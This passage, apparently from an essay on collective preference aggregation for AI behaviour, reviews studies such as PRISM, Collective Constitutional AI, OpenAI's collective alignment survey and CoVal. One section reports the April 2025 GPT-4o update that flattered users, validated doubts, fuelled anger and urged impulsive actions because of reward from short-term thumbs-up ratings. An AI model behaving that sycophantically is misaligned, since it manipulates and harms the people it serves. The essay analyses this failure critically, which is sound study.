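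They also prove that, with k labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best total welfare. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite worth 1, everyone has the same second choice worth almost 1, and all other responses are worth almost nothing. The shared second choice then has a total of nearly k. But by a version of Gibbard's theorem for lotteries, a strategyproof rule can only mix dictators with rules that choose from a fixed pair of responses. A dictator picks her own favourite, which has a total of about 1. With enough possible responses, the fixed pairs will almost never include the shared second choice.

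A random dictatorship reaches this 1/k limit if no utility is below zero, because each labeller has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues find no such minimum because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so a bad policy can have a negative total. Drawing one of the seven people at random gives P with probability 4/7, R with 2/7 and Q with 1/7. The average total is 39.1 out of a possible 44, far more than a seventh, but person 7 gets only about 1.1 of it.

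Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates each labeller's feature weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. If three labellers' weights on detail are −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the first labeller claims −10. The average would fall from 1.33 to −1.67. The method is approximately strategyproof: estimation errors leave labellers some chance to gain by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as each labeller labels more comparisons.

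The guarantee holds only if the developer can set each feature independently. In that case, if the estimates are accurate, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so it would choose YYY for the five voters.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the method approaches the highest total welfare as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. That requires the median weight to approach the average, which happens when the weights are distributed symmetrically but not in every population. If 90% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 10% give it −20, the median is 1 and the average is −1.1. The method would then include the feature even though it lowers total welfare, however many people the developer asked.

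## What happened when groups were asked how an AI should behave?

For several years, researchers and developers have asked real groups to make versions of this choice. In some exercises people compared whole systems, and in others they voted on written principles or ranked single responses. The difference matters because, as Ana's case showed, people can approve of each response and still dislike the overall policy.

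### Voting between systems that people had used

One vote on complete policies comes from an economic game. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, put players in groups of four. One player received 10 coins in each of ten rounds, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each round, every player decided how many coins to pay into a shared fund, which then grew by 60%. A redistribution mechanism, a rule covering every possible combination of payments, divided the fund among the players.

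Three of the mechanisms represent familiar political views. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three players have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the mechanisms divide it as follows.

| Mechanism | Basis for dividing the fund | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
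| Libertarian | Number of coins paid in | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A machine-learning system designed a fourth mechanism. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained the system to win as many votes as possible from these simulated players. Its mechanism resembled the liberal egalitarian one but gave almost nothing to anyone who paid in less than about half their coins.

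New players tried this mechanism and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a further round for money.

| Rival mechanism | Votes | Share for the AI-designed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Designed for simulated players who only maximise their earnings | 736 | 57% |
| Former players trained as referees | 244 | 63% |

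The referees were 61 people who had practised for about an hour. They earned £2 for each vote they won, which gave them a good reason to please the voters.

This design avoids a major weakness of judging single responses, because the players had time to see how each mechanism changed other people's behaviour. But the result depended on how unequal the group was. The AI-designed mechanism won 64.5% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian one when everyone started with 10 coins. In the most unequal groups, where three players started with 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two.

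In unequal groups, the fourth rival paid mainly the three poorer players, who made up three quarters of the electorate. The richer player soon stopped paying in, which left everybody worse off, and the mechanism lost the vote. Though outnumbered, the richer player had some protection because the others needed those coins. The other six people who share the assistant don't depend on person 7 in this way, so a majority could ignore person 7 without making itself worse off.

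### Letting a sample choose for everyone

A developer cannot ask all of its users to try every model for weeks, so a sample chooses for everyone else. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) made it possible to test how well this works. It contains 8,011 conversations from late 2023, in which 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers then used these ratings of single answers to choose between whole models.

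The researchers simulated a choice in which a sample of people picks the model it rates highest on average and everyone else has to use it. Some samples contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from a representative group. Others contained 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The researchers measured welfare by the model's average rating and by how often people rated it highest when it was among the models that answered. They did this for the whole population and for the people left out of each restricted sample, using separate representative groups from the United States and the United Kingdom.

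In the American results, smaller samples were more likely to pick a model with lower average welfare. Samples of men did worse for the population as a whole than representative samples of the same size. Samples of white people did at least as well as representative ones for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white, a loss that the overall average hides.

The most popular model in the United States was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the options. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is fair, but the figure does not mean that a majority would have voted for another model. With four options, a model that 45% of people rank first can still beat each rival head to head if enough of the other 55% rank it second.

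The topic of conversation also affected how models ranked. Zephyr-7b, a small model, did very well when the researchers asked people to discuss something controversial, but not when people could talk about anything. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Location mattered too. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Even people who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in their preferences. So a group that chooses a model by its ratings also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which questions count most.

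These results have limits. The participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which rules out much of what people use assistants for. Averaging the ratings treats one person's 70 as equal to another's, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. The models are also long out of date. Researchers have since assembled larger datasets, including Community Alignment in 2025, which Wojtowicz and colleagues describe as containing over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in five countries.

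### When users like an update at first

Developers also test whole systems by giving different versions to different users and comparing their reactions (A/B testing). A favourable A/B test preceded a well-known failure in 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

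DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that positive user evaluations in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to launch the update, even though some of its own testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI had told the testers to focus on tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" signals and too little to longer-term patterns in what users wanted.

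If that explanation is right, this was Ana's problem on a very large scale. Testing the whole system did not reveal it, so showing people a complete policy is not enough if the test records only their early reactions.

However, OpenAI itself decided both to launch the update and to withdraw it, so the episode was not a group decision. Users complained, but complaints don't show what most users wanted. In its first account of the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also conceded that a single default could not capture every preference among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

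### Voting on principles

Another approach is to ask people what rules an AI system should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) did this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a joint project between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to give responses that fit a list of written principles, called its constitution. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list, and the project replaced it with one from the public.

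The participants were 1,002 adults in the United States, representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had not heard of generative AI. Participants used a modified version of the online platform Polis, where they could agree with, disagree with or pass on other people's statements. They could add their own after voting on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer. The group submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

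The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements. They then used an algorithm to group participants with similar voting patterns, which produced two groups. A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second.

This is similar to the Nash rule, applied to groups instead of individuals. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. If 95% of this group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 90% support overall, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67. A statement with 86% support in each group has less support overall but a higher score, 0.74. The rule still treats individuals alike in the multi-profile sense, because two people who exchanged all their votes would also exchange groups.

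A smaller minority gets much less protection. If 10% of each group strongly object to a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the score is still 0.81. Someone in person 7's position would need a large bloc of similar voters before the rule gave their objection any special weight.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the threshold at a score of 0.723. They matched the number to make the two models comparable and to avoid problems in training, and they acknowledge that no threshold was uniquely correct. They also merged similar statements so that an idea would not count more because several people had submitted it.

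Agreement was high. For a typical statement, the shares of votes for and against differed by about 75 percentage points. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

### Did the public's principles change the model?

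The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept the rest of the training the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and religion.

Human raters found the models about equally helpful and rated Anthropic's version slightly higher for harmlessness. This 22-point Elo gap corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

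Some answers did differ in ways that fit the constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But on a survey of political opinions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often refused to give subjective opinions. A representative public had apparently chosen principles that made the model less likely to express that public's political views. This is consistent, since people can hold strong opinions and still want an assistant to keep out of politics.

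Participants saw no examples of how a model might act on each statement, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the trained model followed its constitution. The researchers selected each principle independently of the others and left the model to resolve any conflicts, so the method has the same weakness as voting on one behaviour at a time. The raters who compared the models came from a commercial labelling service, so their judgements do not show whether the 1,002 participants would have chosen the model trained on their own principles.

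### Ranking responses to revise a written policy

OpenAI later tried the reverse approach, collecting judgements of single responses and turning them into rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking.

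OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having a version of GPT-5 rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with this automated ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

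The 80% figure depends partly on how GPT-5 interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec is underspecified, so one sentence can support several rankings. It also acknowledges that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the measured agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the written rules.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and tested whether it made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as people's concern that an assistant should recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the manual method would be hard to use with many more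 participants.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It says it adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It planned to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Model Spec. Reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging one answer, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

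Some of this caution is justified, because a single answer may look harmless even when a policy of always giving it is dangerous, and a survey of single answers can't settle whether the policy is safe. But the company could have described the wider risks to participants and asked them again. It did not check the final proposals with them, which it lists among the study's limitations.

### Giving criteria different weights

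The same survey asked people what a good answer should contain. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned their responses into a public dataset in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

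A response earns points for each criterion it satisfies. The number of points is the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest possible score for that prompt.

Unlike rankings, the ratings record how much people care, but the formula gives people very unequal influence. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average gets 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10. The fixed scale also limits how strongly anyone can object. If 15 people rate a criterion at 2 and one person rates it at −10, the average is still positive, even if that person would suffer terribly from it.

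Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes both a request to leave out religious commentary and a request to explain the Islamic context, while the shorter one includes neither. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

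The researchers tested both versions on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. These people ranked new responses, preferring the higher-scoring one in a little over 60% of pairs. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores correctly predicted the order of about three quarters of the pairs. The score is a much better guide to the group's overall ranking than to any one person's preferences.

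The full and short versions made almost equally accurate predictions. This suggests that a developer can discard most of the criteria, including those that conflict with the dominant view, with little loss of accuracy. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a method has preserved minority views.

### Trying several rules on the same preferences

None of these exercises applied several aggregation rules to the same group to compare the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues made that comparison by simulation, using the same choices about kidneys, donated food, trolley problems and language-model responses from which they measured the loss under a random dictatorship. The food data came from only 19 people, all connected with a food charity, and the language-model data from more than 2,000. Participants judged individual pairs of options, and the researchers calculated how well off each person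 would be under a complete model.

A random dictatorship lost a good deal of total welfare but distributed welfare more evenly. When people chose almost without error, welfare varied least between individuals under this rule in all four settings, with pooled training a distant second. A group that cares about equality may therefore accept some loss of total welfare. But on the language-model data, both a random dictatorship and pooled training left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

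A floor on each person's welfare prevents such losses, but a few people's floors were hard to meet, and everyone else would have done better if one of those people had not taken part. This gives a group an incentive to exclude them, so the group should decide who has standing before anyone calculates how much including each person would reduce the others' welfare.

In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features should count in an option's favour but disagreed about how much each should count. In the trolley and language-model data, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

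Estimating how one person's participation affects another takes a lot of data. The researchers split each person's answers into two random halves and made separate estimates from each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys, where people had answered hundreds of questions, but 0.39 for language models and 0.08 for trolley problems. A typical participant gives a few dozen answers about a language model, which is too few for a developer to say with much confidence whose participation harms whom.

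### Agreement, minorities and the final decision

The studies differ in what people judged and in what their judgements could change.

| Exercise | What people judged | What the result determined |
|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues | Whole mechanisms, after using both | Which mechanism players preferred for a further paid round |
| Kirk and colleagues | Single responses | The model chosen in a simulation |
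| GPT-4o update | A whole system in use | Evidence for the company's decision to launch |
| Huang and colleagues | Written principles | The constitution of an experimental model |
| OpenAI's survey | Single responses | Proposals for internal review |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Criteria for single responses | A public dataset and scoring method |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Pairs of options | Simulated welfare under several rules |

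People seem to agree more about general principles than about particular systems. Most participants in the American project supported most of the statements, whereas no model in the PRISM study was the first choice of even half the people who saw it. These figures are not directly comparable, because a group can more easily agree with one statement than prefer the same answer out of four. But Huang and colleagues also point out that people can support a principle and disagree about how to apply it. For example, a developer can't learn from votes for "be unbiased" which answer about abortion the voters would consider unbiased.

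Several methods protected minorities only when they were large or when others needed them. Group-aware consensus protected large blocs of opinion, and the richer players in the economic game could refuse to pay. Kirk and colleagues noticed the losses to non-white people because they measured that group separately. OpenAI says its survey focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement for future research. None of these exercises asked people in person 7's position to judge a policy that would expose them to other users.

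The developers kept the final decision about their products. Players in the economic game voted on a mechanism for their own next round, but participants in the language-model studies had no comparable say over a system they would later use. None of these accounts describes a developer that promised in advance to deploy whatever the group chose. OpenAI's survey shows why such a promise would matter. Public opinion could change the Model Spec only where people disagreed with it, and OpenAI decided which of their views to adopt.
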